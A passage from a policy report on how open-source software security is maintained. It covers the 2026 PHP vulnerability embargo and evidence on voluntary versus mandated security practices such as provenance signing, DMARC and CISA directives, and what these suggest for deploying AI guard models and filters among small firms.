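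The patches came out on 21 October, ten weeks after Calif's report. Heartbleed took six days, but PHP's maintainers had a harder repair and were also trying to protect websites before attackers learned what to look for. Anyone can work out what a patch repairs by comparing the old code with the new, and an expert interviewed in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) said that most attackers can then use AI to build a working attack in under an hour. So the maintainers, OpenAI, Wiz, the web security company Cloudflare and others kept the flaws secret for two months while they prepared defences and got fixes to the largest web hosts.

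The flaws stayed secret until the afternoon of 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their reference numbers began to circulate online. PHP's maintainers published a warning that evening and issued the patches the next day.

People disagree about who was to blame for the leak. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the Foundation accused the security firm Chainguard of breaking the agreed embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a user of the forum Hacker News apologised for posting the numbers there, had not known of any embargo, and was one of several people leaking. An embargo is one of Varian's weakest-link problems because it depends on the least careful person who knows the secret. The forum user had never agreed to keep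 quiet, so posting the numbers broke no promise.

No patch was available overnight, so governments in Europe, Nintendo and hundreds of other website owners switched their sites off. The Association of Charitable Foundations, a British membership body, closed its knowledge-sharing platform while developers checked it, according to Civil Society's *Charities urged to act after PHP cybersecurity flaws found* (2026). Precautions like these caused most of the visible disruption on 21 October.

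Cloudflare later counted millions of attempted attacks. Elizabeth Barron, who directs the PHP Foundation, told Reuters that the foundation had no evidence that any attack had succeeded before the flaws became public, or on patched sites afterwards (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says*, The Kathmandu Post, 2026). Amazon did record an attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), but that attempt may have failed. Still, someone outside the group evidently knew about the flaws before the leak. Whittaker suggests that they either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Independent discovery is quite plausible, since Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reached the same root cause within two weeks.

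### After the patches

The security team has begun deciding by majority and encouraging compromise, which addresses the cause of the long delay more directly than any grant could. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, OpenAI has used the PHP case to draw up a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds, under which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

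*PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw became public two days after the October patches. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) probably describes the same one. It reports that the Foundation judged the flaw to need "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left the repair for a routine release. The team reasoned similarly in 2024, when it set the original problem aside because nobody could exploit it, but this time it scheduled the repair.

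On 19 November the project fixed 17 flaws, seven of them critical. In *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, Arghire (2026) reports that one of the seven came from an incomplete repair in October. In *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities*, Bar (2026) warns that October's stopgap defences do not block all the new attacks, though Wiz, Bar's employer, had not yet seen anyone use these attacks. Log4j went through a similar run of follow-up releases in 2021. Researchers who look closely at one part of a program tend to find more flaws there.

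Staffing is still thin. Barron told Reuters in October that she was the Foundation's only full-time employee, working with 14 mostly part-time contractors. The PHP security team had closed 106 invalid or duplicate reports since July and still had a backlog, according to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. Alpha-Omega's grant, which the Foundation announced in May, pays for one full-time security post for six months. Unless somebody renews the grant, that post ends at about the time of the seven November fixes.

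### What PHP says for and against voluntary action

OpenAI, Wiz and Calif looked for flaws in PHP and helped repair them at their own expense, though no law required them to do either. Competitors kept a valuable secret for most of two months. Whittaker had expected mass break-ins on the first day but reports that none came. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, is less generous and describes an exemplary process that broke down at the critical moment. But the first ten weeks probably did more good than the last two days did harm, since the largest hosts had time to prepare.

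Grants also helped. A public audit led to the first sign of the problem, and by the time Calif's report arrived, Alpha-Omega's money had paid for a security engineer and the Foundation had hired a developer to handle reports. The Foundation says that without the funding it could not have had several people working on the repair full time. PHP Architect's *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*, a podcast episode from November, goes further and credits the funding for PHP being ready. Both are appeals for donations. The dates support their claims for August to October 2026, but not for the previous two years, when the repair kept stalling even though the Foundation was spending more than ever.

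Voluntary action was least effective among website operators. PHP 8.1 and older versions no longer get fixes, and roughly half of all PHP websites run them, according to Joviane Jardim of the security firm Detectify, who told Greig that usually "nobody is watching them either". Coordination cannot patch a server that its owner has forgotten. Whittaker adds that the world was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

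The case applies only partly to AI. A few companies host most of the widely used closed models, so they could prepare a shared defence in private, much as the big web hosts did. Copies of open-weight models are more like old PHP sites, because whoever installed each copy has to notice that a newer filter exists. Working attacks also proved that PHP's flaws were real. A suspicion about a gap in a safety test seldom gets such proof, so it could sit in a backlog for much longer than the one in 2024 did.

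Repairing PHP also did not delay any of OpenAI's products or cast doubt on its models, and it showed off what those models can do. The help was generous, but it is weak evidence of how a developer behaves when the flaw is in its own model and the remedy is to postpone a release.

### What case reports cannot show

Neglected projects that never fail don't get case reports. Miller and colleagues' figures imply about 4,200 abandoned packages on npm alone over six years, and a handful of famous disasters are almost no evidence of how many of those ever hurt anyone. Case reports also miss quiet successes. If a paid maintainer fixed a serious flaw in 2019 before anyone else noticed it, there was no incident to report. The famous cases therefore make neglect look more dangerous than it usually is, and funding less useful.

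The cases show convincingly how having too few people can lead to a disaster, but not how much a larger team lowers the risk. OpenSSL, Log4j and XZ all relied on very few people, but so did 64 per cent of the most used projects in *Census III*. If three failures struck the most used projects at random, all three would hit thinly staffed ones about a quarter of the time (0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.26).

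Most accounts come from interested parties. The Foundation wants sponsors, OpenAI wants projects to use its programme and Wiz sells security products. The most believable parts are those that embarrass the organisation that published them, such as the Foundation's description of its own stalled decisions.

These cases also cannot show what a rule would have done, because each happened only once and mostly without one. A duty to repair exploitable flaws quickly might not have applied to PHP in 2024, when nobody knew the flaw was exploitable. A duty on website owners to run supported versions would have targeted the larger exposure, but somebody would have had to check millions of sites. If large commercial users had been required to contribute to upkeep, the money might have paid for the missing specialists two years earlier, or it might have gone to new features while the security team still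 waited for consensus. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which puts security duties on makers of digital products, was not yet fully in force. The closest thing to a test is CISA's Log4j order, which bound federal agencies but not private companies. However, the two groups differed in so many other ways that a difference in their outcomes would prove little.

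## Adoption when a security practice is optional, encouraged or required

CISA's Log4j order is a poor test of how well compulsion works, but there is better evidence from other security practices. For some, researchers counted users while the practice was optional and again after someone began to encourage or require it. For others, a requirement exempted some organisations, which can serve as a comparison. The pressure to adopt ranges from none to a federal directive with a deadline. Adoption counts can mislead, because an organisation can install a security measure and leave it set to do nothing.

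### A free tool on its own

An attacker who steals a maintainer's login or publishing token can release a malicious version of a popular package under the maintainer's name. Provenance, a signed record (also called an attestation) of the automated build that produced a release, makes this easier to spot because a release without it stands out if earlier ones had it. Signing used to require maintainers to keep a secret key safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a short-lived certificate tied to the build system's identity, so the maintainer has no long-term key to lose.

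Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, measured adoption in five package registries up to September 2026. On npm, 51.4 per cent of popular packages and 25.9 per cent of randomly drawn ones had provenance signed in this way. The samples include only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. In one sample, only about one in seven randomly drawn packages met that condition, so the share of all npm packages with such provenance is almost certainly lower.

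Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires publishers to sign every file with PGP, an older signing method, and 99 per cent of the sampled packages have a PGP signature. Sigstore signatures are optional there, and about 0.1 per cent of releases have them. The gap somewhat overstates the effect of the requirement, because publishers who already have to sign with PGP gain less from signing again. The PGP signature also does little unless someone checks it, and Maven's own download tool doesn't check it by default.

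Making a security practice convenient can achieve some of what a rule would. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), by the security firm that built the feature with PyPI, explains that most projects already using trusted publishing would not have to change anything. Trusted publishing lets a registry recognise a project's build system directly, so the project doesn't need to store a token that someone could steal. At launch, just over 5 per cent of PyPI's 360 most downloaded projects published attestations, according to Sigstore. By September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found them for 40 per cent of sampled PyPI packages. The two samples differ, so the exact increase is uncertain, but it is large for an optional feature.

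Adoption was still too slow for GitHub, which runs npm. The company had meant to let trusted publishing spread organically after npm introduced it in July 2025, but wrote in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that "attackers have shown us that they are not waiting".

Far fewer people check provenance than publish it. In November 2025 pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, gained an option to refuse any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. The option is off by default, and Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had switched it on. With the option on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 1.6 per cent of popular packages and 7.6 per cent of recently updated ones. Most of these failures came from genuine releases that a maintainer had published by hand. A single security fix for the semver package caused 14 of the 16 failures among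 popular packages. Of the repositories that use the option, 37 per cent have exempted some releases from the check.

The benefit is modest so far. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The option would have flagged 17 of those releases, but the attackers could have evaded it for 15 of those 17 by adding evidence of their own. A strict rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41, because registries usually remove malicious releases within hours. pnpm's developers have since made a looser version of this rule the default.

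### A free tool and a warning

In April 2014, the fix for the Heartbleed flaw was free to every affected server operator, and the flaw was in the news worldwide. Academic researchers then measured the added effect of warning operators individually.

The team scanned the internet on 24 April, more than two weeks after the flaw became public, and found 588,686 vulnerable machines. It left out embedded devices, which made up 56 per cent of them, because many of their administrators could not install a fix. It also left out machines at Amazon and at one large European address registry, because neither organisation managed the machines directly. It then looked up contacts for the rest and randomly split the 4,648 it found into two groups. Group A got an e-mail on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a recovery guide. Group B got the same e-mail on 7 May.

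| Time after Group A's e-mail | Group A had begun repairs | Group B had begun repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days, just before Group B's e-mail | 39.5% | 26.8% |
| Within a few weeks, both groups warned | about 57% | about 57% |

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison between organisations that chose to act and those that didn't. A warning raised the share of contacts that had begun repairs by about 13 percentage points in eight days. But a contact only had to repair one machine on its list to count as having begun, and more than two-fifths had not done even that after a warning and weeks of publicity.

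Many of those who did act took only some of the recommended steps. An attacker could have used Heartbleed to steal a website's private key, so sites were advised to install the patch and then replace the certificate that proves their identity to browsers. Among popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after disclosure, about 73 per cent of machines were patched within a month, but only 10 per cent of sites replaced their certificates. Of the sites that did, 14 per cent reused the old private key, which gave them no protection against anyone who had already stolen it.

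Later trials were less encouraging. In one, researchers warned the operators of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites, which did marginally better than a control group, though the difference was statistically significant. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a trial on more than 24,000 domains to find out why the vast majority of systems stay unpatched even though many operators find warnings helpful. Part of the difference is probably that Heartbleed was much better known than an ordinary website flaw. Some warnings also never reach an operator. In the Heartbleed trial, half of the replies to the first e-mails were delivery failures.

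The Heartbleed experiment would be hard to repeat with AI safety tools. The Heartbleed team could scan the whole internet to see which machines had the flaw, but deployers of open-weight models leave no public sign of whether they also run a guard model, or which version. A model host could write to everyone who had downloaded an outdated filter while logged in, but it would miss deployers who never installed one.

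### A demand from a dominant platform

Websites need a certificate to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began offering free certificates in December 2015. It also removed most of the work of getting one, because software on the website's server requests and renews the certificate automatically. When the service opened, fewer than 40 per cent of pages loaded in the Firefox browser used HTTPS. The share was about 58 per cent in June 2017 and 81 per cent in February 2020.

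Browser makers were pushing sites to encrypt at the same time. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for a password or card number, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Google had also slightly favoured encrypted sites in its search results since 2014. There was no control group, so the figures can't separate the effect of free certificates from that of the warning, and each made the other more effective. If certificates had still been expensive, the warning would have put a financial burden on small sites, and without the warning, owners whose sites already worked would have had little reason to change them.

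Small sites adopted encryption widely because many of their owners didn't have to do anything. In 2016, for example, WordPress.com switched on encryption for all the sites it hosts, using Let's Encrypt certificates. Adoption was also hard to fake, since the browser checks the certificate on every visit.

Package registries have even more control over their publishers than browsers have over websites. Two of them, npm and PyPI, require two-factor login, which adds a second proof of identity to the password, such as a code from a phone. In February 2022, npm began requiring it for the maintainers of its 100 most relied-upon packages, and it then extended the rule to other important packages. By the start of 2024, PyPI required it for everyone who uploads. Adoption is complete among the people these rules cover because they cannot publish without it.

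Complete adoption did not stop account theft. In September 2025 a fake support message tricked the maintainer of two widely used npm packages, chalk and debug, into handing over a password and a login code. In six of Santos-Grueiro's 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026, the attacker held only a publishing token, which can be used without logging in. GitHub therefore plans to abolish the oldest kind of token, make the others expire sooner and require stronger forms of two-factor login, according to RedMonk (2026).

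The mandate also burdened volunteers. In July 2022 the author of atomicwrites, a small Python package that PyPI had labelled critical, deleted it and uploaded it again to remove the label. The deletion removed old versions that other projects relied on. Most maintainers complied without protest, but an unpaid author who doesn't want to comply has to stop publishing.

A requirement from e-mail providers shows how much the effect of a platform's rule depends on the minimum it sets. Anyone can forge the "from" address on an e-mail, and DMARC is a free standard that helps prevent this. The owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes a record that tells mail servers what to do with messages that fail an authentication check. Under "reject", servers refuse the message, and under "quarantine", they put it in the junk folder. Under "none", they treat it like any other message, although the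 owner can get reports of the failures. "None" is a sensible first step, because an owner needs those reports to find legitimate services that send mail on its behalf, but as a permanent setting it doesn't stop any forgery.

Few domains used DMARC while it was optional. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found it on 4.6 per cent of the domains of the million most visited websites in 2017. A wider scan, described in APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024), found it on 15.9 million of 280 million active domains, or under 6 per cent. Among those that had it, the share with a policy of "none" had fallen from 67.7 to 55.5 per cent in a year.

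That scan almost certainly predates February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began to require DMARC records from anyone sending bulk mail to their users. Google applied the rule to senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses, and accepted a policy of "none". A more recent Internet Society survey of highly ranked domains found DMARC on 58.1 per cent. Of those, 64 per cent use "quarantine" or "reject", so about 37 per cent of the surveyed domains ask receivers to act on forged mail. The requirement is a plausible cause of much of the growth, but the surveys sampled different domains, and there were other pressures too.

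This requirement largely did not apply to small organisations because they send too little mail. Those that buy their e-mail service from a large provider seem more likely to use DMARC. After adjusting for domain rank, the Internet Society found DMARC on 89.4 per cent of domains using Microsoft 365 and 80.6 per cent of those using Google Workspace. This may be partly because organisations that pay for such a service are more careful in general.

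### A legal order on e-mail

In October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to adopt DMARC. The order, CISA's *BOD 18-01*, gave them 90 days to publish at least a policy of "none" and a year to reach "reject". Each agency had to submit a plan within 30 days and then report progress every month, and the department ran its own scans. The order did not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence agency systems.

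Estimates of adoption before and after the order vary with which domains are included and what counts as adoption. Security Today's *Only Two-Thirds of Federal Domains Meet Email Security Deadline* (2018) quotes a department official who said adoption rose from 8 to 67 per cent. Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018) reports two counts of full compliance at the deadline, 57 per cent by the e-mail security firm Valimail and 74 per cent by its competitor Agari and the Global Cyber Alliance. Valimail's figure a year earlier was 4 per cent. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national cybersecurity rules, puts DMARC adoption at about 14 per cent when the order was issued, over 91 per cent within eighteen months and over 99 per cent eventually.

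All of these show a huge rise in adoption, and comparison with the exempt agencies makes it likely that the order caused most of it. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) lists Agari's results for every agency, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which were exempt. The first two rows of the table below separate the exempt agencies from the rest. The last row comes from eWeek's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*, which quotes Agari's founder on the 500 largest American companies shortly before the deadline.

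| Group, 2018 | Has a DMARC record | Policy of "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Federal domains under the order (about 1,080) | 90% | 79% |
| Defence and intelligence domains on the same list (65) | 6% | 0% |
| Fortune 500 companies | about a third | 5% |

The exempt group is small, and military and intelligence agencies differ from a civilian ministry in many ways. But they are part of the same government and could use the same free standard, and none of their 65 domains had reached "reject". Only one in twenty of the companies had done so, although they had a commercial reason to protect their customers from forged mail.

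Many of the compliant domains were easy cases because they did not send e-mail. Valimail put their share at 63 per cent, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018). Setting "reject" on an unused domain takes minutes and still has some value, because a criminal can forge mail from any .gov address. A domain that sends mail takes much more work, since every outside service that sends newsletters or notices for the agency has to pass the checks first. Agari counted 278 domains that had no policy or only monitored, and 250 of them sent mail.

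Small agencies did badly. About 60 of the covered agencies on Agari's list have a single domain, and only about a third of those had reached "reject", compared with roughly four in five of the domains belonging to larger owners. Most of the 60 are small bodies like the Marine Mammal Commission, though a few, such as Amtrak and the Smithsonian, are large organisations with one web address. The Executive Office of the President also did badly despite its size, with no DMARC record on more than half of its 25 domains.

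State and local governments, which the order doesn't cover, are still far behind. Lokentra's *Only 47.2% of Government Domains Have DMARC* is based on about 36,000 American public-sector domains. The 47.2 per cent is a rough guide, because the site resembles a vendor's marketing and some of the breakdowns don't match the total.

Because DMARC records are public, the department, three rival companies and any journalist could check every agency's compliance with the order on the day of the deadline. Rules on AI testing can't count on such checks, because outsiders cannot see whether a developer ran a test before release.

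### A legal order on repairs

An agency has to set up DMARC correctly only once, but it has to keep repairing software flaws. In November 2021 CISA started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Directive BOD 22-01 required federal civilian agencies to repair each flaw by a set date. Everyone else could use the list for free. The directive required agencies to report their progress but set no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

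Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by a firm that rates organisations' security, found that organisations repaired an average of 40 per cent of the listed flaws by CISA's deadline. Agencies bound by the directive were 63 per cent more likely than others to meet the deadline. For example, if other organisations repaired 38 of every 100 flaws on time, the agencies would have repaired about 62.

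CISA's own figures show a similar pattern. SecurityWeek reports that the number of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 per cent at federal agencies and by 31 per cent among local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which had the same information but no duty to act on it. CISA has an interest in showing that its directive worked, and federal agencies have more staff than a county government. But Bitsight, whose figures do not come from the regulator, measured a gap in the same direction.

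More recent numbers are worse. In 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the listed flaws, down from 38 per cent the year before, according to Verizon data cited by Tenable (2026). The median time to repair rose from 32 to 43 days, according to *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026). These figures don't separate federal agencies from companies, so they can't show whether the directive lost its effect. However, organisations didn't fully repair most of the listed flaws, even though they had a free and authoritative list of the most urgent repairs.

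In June 2026 CISA replaced the directive with BOD 26-04, which orders agencies to repair the riskiest flaws fast and lets them defer the rest (CISA, 2026). Its four criteria are whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack and how much control a successful attacker would gain (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

The new directive has also spread beyond the agencies. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has given providers until 7 December 2026 to adopt matching rules on finding and repairing flaws (FedRAMP, 2026). A cloud company can avoid these rules by giving up its federal customers, but few large ones will want to.

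### Does compulsion improve security or only compliance?

The strongest evidence against requiring security practices comes from American health care. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared proactive spending on measures such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection, made before any security failure, with spending made in response to one. Their sample covered 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. Proactive spending was associated with fewer later failures and was more cost-effective, but it did less good where a law required it.

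Kwon and Johnson's appendices give enough detail to calculate how much less proactive security spending reduces failures where the law applies. They estimated a hazard model, in which each factor multiplies the rate at which organisations suffer security failures, so a factor below 1 means fewer failures. In the version that measures security controls by their cost, each extra unit of proactive spending multiplies the failure rate by 0.960. Where the law applies, the rate is also multiplied by 1.032, giving a combined factor of about 0.991. A unit of spending therefore cuts failures by about 1 per cent where the law applies, compared with 4 per cent where it does not.

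In the same model, the law itself multiplies the failure rate by 0.212, a reduction of nearly four-fifths for an organisation that spends nothing extra. The study suggests that each additional dollar has less effect under a law, perhaps because managers spend the money to satisfy the mandate without working out which threats they face. This loss outweighs the law's benefit only at high levels of spending, so the study doesn't support leaving everyone to act voluntarily.

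These are associations, although Kwon and Johnson corrected for the possibility that organisations which invest early differ from the rest. States that pass security laws may differ from those that do not, and a four-fifths reduction is implausibly large for the effect of a law alone. The medical records systems of 2005 to 2009 also differ greatly from today's.

Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but made no difference in those with mature ones. This suggests that compulsion mainly benefits organisations with less developed security. A hospital without a security team can learn from a checklist what to do, while one with a good team gains little from it. Most small deployers of AI don't have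 such a team.

The gains can also be brief. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, found that hospitals that declared they had met the first stage of a federal standard for electronic records had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the year after. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and then fell, while malicious breaches by staff were not linked to meeting the standard. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) offer a reason for such mixed results. American law requires a baseline of security spending from hospitals, and some adopt the technology symbolically, so they benefit less than those that change how they work.

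This objection applies less to DMARC and certificates than to hospital spending. A "reject" policy blocks forged mail that fails the checks, whatever the agency's motives for publishing it, and encryption works equally well on reluctant and enthusiastic websites. Choosing between a better firewall and training for the night staff takes judgement, and a compelled organisation may use less of it. AI safety involves both kinds of duty. Running a guard model in front of a chatbot is close to switching on a setting, while looking for dangerous abilities that nobody has thought of yet depends almost entirely on judgement and effort.

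### Who could make the demand in AI

Browser makers can push websites to adopt security practices because visitors arrive through the browser, which can check a certificate in milliseconds. Package registries can push maintainers because maintainers who publish elsewhere lose most of their users. Three kinds of AI business are in a similar position.

Model hosts are the nearest equivalent of a package registry. Hugging Face, the largest, stores open-weight models that anyone can download. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) covers signing practices on Hugging Face, PyPI, Maven Central and Docker Hub, and its findings point to the importance of the registries' managers and signing infrastructure. Hugging Face already scans uploads for malicious code. It could also refuse to list a model without published safety test results, but it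 seems to leave such tests to the publisher.

Once a model has been downloaded, its host can't see what happens to it. Kalu and Davis (2025) point out in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that a registry's security checks do not automatically carry over when a file passes through mirrors, company proxies and other people's copies. A signature can show that a copy is the original file, but not that whoever runs the copy has kept the filter that came with it.

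Cloud providers have more control because they run the models as well as store them. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, and customers need the company's approval to turn them off. This is the clearest case of an AI business acting as the browser did, and it suits small deployers, who get a filter without choosing one. But a customer can rent plain computing power from the same company and run an open-weight model on it with no filter at all. A provider that was alone in imposing filters on those customers would risk losing them to rivals.

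Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. This requirement is about as modest as a DMARC policy of "none", since a developer can add a reporting button and ignore the reports. It doesn't cover chatbots on websites or agents that companies run internally.

None of the three appears to make independent safety testing a condition of service, and they have less reason to than browser makers had to push for encryption. Encrypted websites cost Google almost nothing and protected the users of its browser. Google and Microsoft also train AI models themselves, so a strict test for other people's models would soon raise questions about their own. The largest developers depend less on other companies' platforms than a small website depends on Chrome. Platform pressure is therefore much more likely to work on the thousands of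 deployers who rent or download models than on the few companies that build the most powerful ones.

A government could use its purchasing to push the platforms, as FedRAMP has done with security repairs, by requiring any cloud service that sells to federal agencies to put a filter in front of the open-weight models it hosts. Someone would still have to define what counts as a working filter. A browser only has to check that a certificate is valid, but a cloud provider would need an agreed test of what the filter blocks, with a passing score high enough to fail a filter that lets nearly everything through.

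## Surveys and reports from small deployers

Some cloud providers filter by default, but a small firm that runs a downloaded model has to find, install and maintain a filter itself. British official statistics come close to counting the firms that do this, but they cover safeguards in general rather than tools specifically.

### AI use and safeguards by size of firm

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned two large surveys that cover AI. Interviewers for *AI Adoption Research* telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five staff between February and May 2025 and asked for the person in charge of technology. Sixteen per cent of the businesses used AI, ranging from 14 per cent of micro firms, the smallest group, to 36 per cent of large ones. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research firm Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses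 between August and December 2025 and found that 21 per cent had adopted some AI tools. The share was 39 per cent among medium firms and 45 per cent among large ones.

In other surveys, the share of small firms using AI ranges from a fifth to a half, largely because the surveys define use differently. *Major jump in tech adoption*, from ISER at the University of Essex, reports that half of small and medium firms were using AI by early 2026, based on a survey with the British Chambers of Commerce. The Chambers had found 35 per cent of firms using it in 2025. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* describes a 2026 survey of 1,320 micro and small firms, in which 21 per cent used AI regularly and 6 per cent had built it into daily work across the business.

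Ipsos also found that 24 per cent of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had security practices or processes to manage its risks. Another 38 per cent planned to introduce some within a year, and 31 per cent had no plans to. These percentages include firms that were only considering AI and had less reason to prepare. But even if every firm with safeguards was already using AI, those firms would make up only about 35 per cent of AI users (0.24 × 31 ÷ 21).

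A "practice or process" does not have to involve software. A firm that tells staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot has such a practice, so the share of firms running an AI safety tool must be lower than 24 per cent, and could be far lower.

Most firms rely on people instead. In the telephone survey, 84 per cent of AI users reported at least some human checking of AI output. The exact question is unclear because DSIT printed a different question beneath the result. In 100 follow-up interviews, only a few businesses described a set procedure, usually a checklist. More often, whoever had used the AI was responsible for checking its output. One large firm said "there is no oversight required" for its use of ChatGPT.

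Many of these firms don't need a guard model, because someone who reads a chatbot's draft blog post before publishing it is already filtering the output. Among businesses that used AI or planned to, 65 per cent expected to invest in off-the-shelf applications over the next year, and only 22 per cent in building their own. The firms that need a guard model are those whose customers use the AI directly, like the small utilities or production business that told Ipsos its only AI was a tightly restricted website chatbot. DSIT published no separate figure for this group, so its surveys cannot show how many firms that need a guard model lack one.

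Data Centre Solutions' *Cyber security climbs the SMB agenda as AI pressure exposes resilience gaps* reports that 22 per cent of small and medium firms had no dedicated protections for their AI applications. This seems to suggest that the other 78 per cent did, which is much higher than Ipsos's 24 per cent, but the 78 per cent probably includes firms with very little protection. IDC's *Navigating the age of AI* (2026), which presents the same research, found that 84 per cent of micro businesses were unprepared for AI-related threats or taking only early steps. Sage, an accounting software company that sells to these firms, was behind the research.

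Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed a different group, the people most interested in AI safety tools. They asked member organisations of the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and nonprofits, about their practices in 2024. About half of the 110 responses came from enterprises. On average, respondents rated their concern about safety in their applications at about 8 out of 10. They most often asked for better safety tests, because they did not trust the existing ones, followed by automated red teaming and better filters. Two-thirds had never seen a use of AI that was too risky to deploy.

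Meta and IBM led the group that ran the survey, and both publish guard models, so they had an interest in finding demand for them. The respondents had joined an AI association, which makes them a poor guide to the average small business. Still, legal pressure was already part of why this unusually willing group wanted the tools. They cited legal concerns first, regulation second and customer satisfaction third, and the law they most often had in mind was the EU's AI Act, wherever they were based.

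### A policy on paper and a control that runs

The breaches survey allows a closer comparison between having a cyber security policy and running security controls. Fifty-two per cent of small businesses had a formal policy covering cyber security risks, down from 59 per cent a year earlier. But a policy is neither necessary nor sufficient for protection. Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate, requires basic controls in five areas, including firewalls and software updates. Only 17 per cent of businesses had heard of it and 5 per cent held it, yet 24 per cent had controls in all five areas.

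The most common controls need little attention. Eighty-one per cent of businesses had up-to-date malware protection and 74 per cent had firewalls, both of which usually come with a computer or router. Two-factor login, which takes setting up and inconveniences staff, was in place at 47 per cent. Only 30 per cent monitored what users did, and 19 per cent had run any staff training or awareness activity. A guard model that a cloud provider runs by default needs little attention, like a firewall, but a small firm that installs its own also has to supervise it, which is closer to user monitoring.

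Customers and insurers can also push small firms towards a standard. The share of small businesses with Cyber Essentials certificates rose from 5 to 12 per cent in a year. One small technology business was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it", and a charity said insurance would be prohibitively expensive without it. Small firms often don't hold their own suppliers to a standard. Only 15 per cent of all businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. A medium-sized wholesaler or retailer told Ipsos that it had bought customer-management software without two-factor login, even though it had raised the problem beforehand.

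### What a free tool still costs

Free software removes the licence fee, which may be a small part of the total cost. Coop, ROOST's review console, still takes work to deploy. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes a set-up with four databases and data stores, as well as the server, the reviewers' interface and a program that works through the queue. Version 1.0 cut the memory Coop needs from 20 gigabytes to 8, which lowered the price of a basic server to about $10 a month, according to Off Protocol's host, Alex Garnett. But Garnett, who had just installed it, found no complete example of how to send a platform's messages into Coop. Juliet Shen of ROOST agreed that this was the last missing piece of the deployment guide.

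A firm also has to write its rules in a form that a model can apply. At ROOST's workshop *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026), participants were to bring rules on one topic and three to five examples, run them through several open models, and see where the models disagreed with them or with one another. The organisers wanted to explore what happens when a rule is ambiguous or when two reasonable people read it differently. ROOST offers ready-made policies to start from, including some contributed by the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online. A deployer still has to decide what it will tolerate. For example, PolicyLM, a small guard model from the company Musubi, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, according to ROOST, so the deployer has to choose the score at which to hold back a message.

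Reviewers then have to read what the model flags. If nobody does, the firm must either let flagged messages through or block them all, including those from customers who have done nothing wrong. Some free tools make review a condition of use. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI offers its detector of child sexual abuse images free to approved applicants, who must be able to review and report flagged material.

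If customers write in a language the tool handles badly, the firm has to collect its own test examples in that language, pay for more human review or accept a weaker filter. A small business serving immigrants may need several languages at once, while a large company can spread the cost of each language over many more users.

Updates continue for as long as the firm uses the tool. Within days of releasing Coop 1.0, ROOST released version 1.0.1 to fix faults found immediately after the launch. During 2026 it also added several guard models to its collection, so a deployer that wants the best one has to keep comparing them. ROOST promises in its roadmap to keep versions without AI features available, but says that support for the early ones will depend on a long-term policy.

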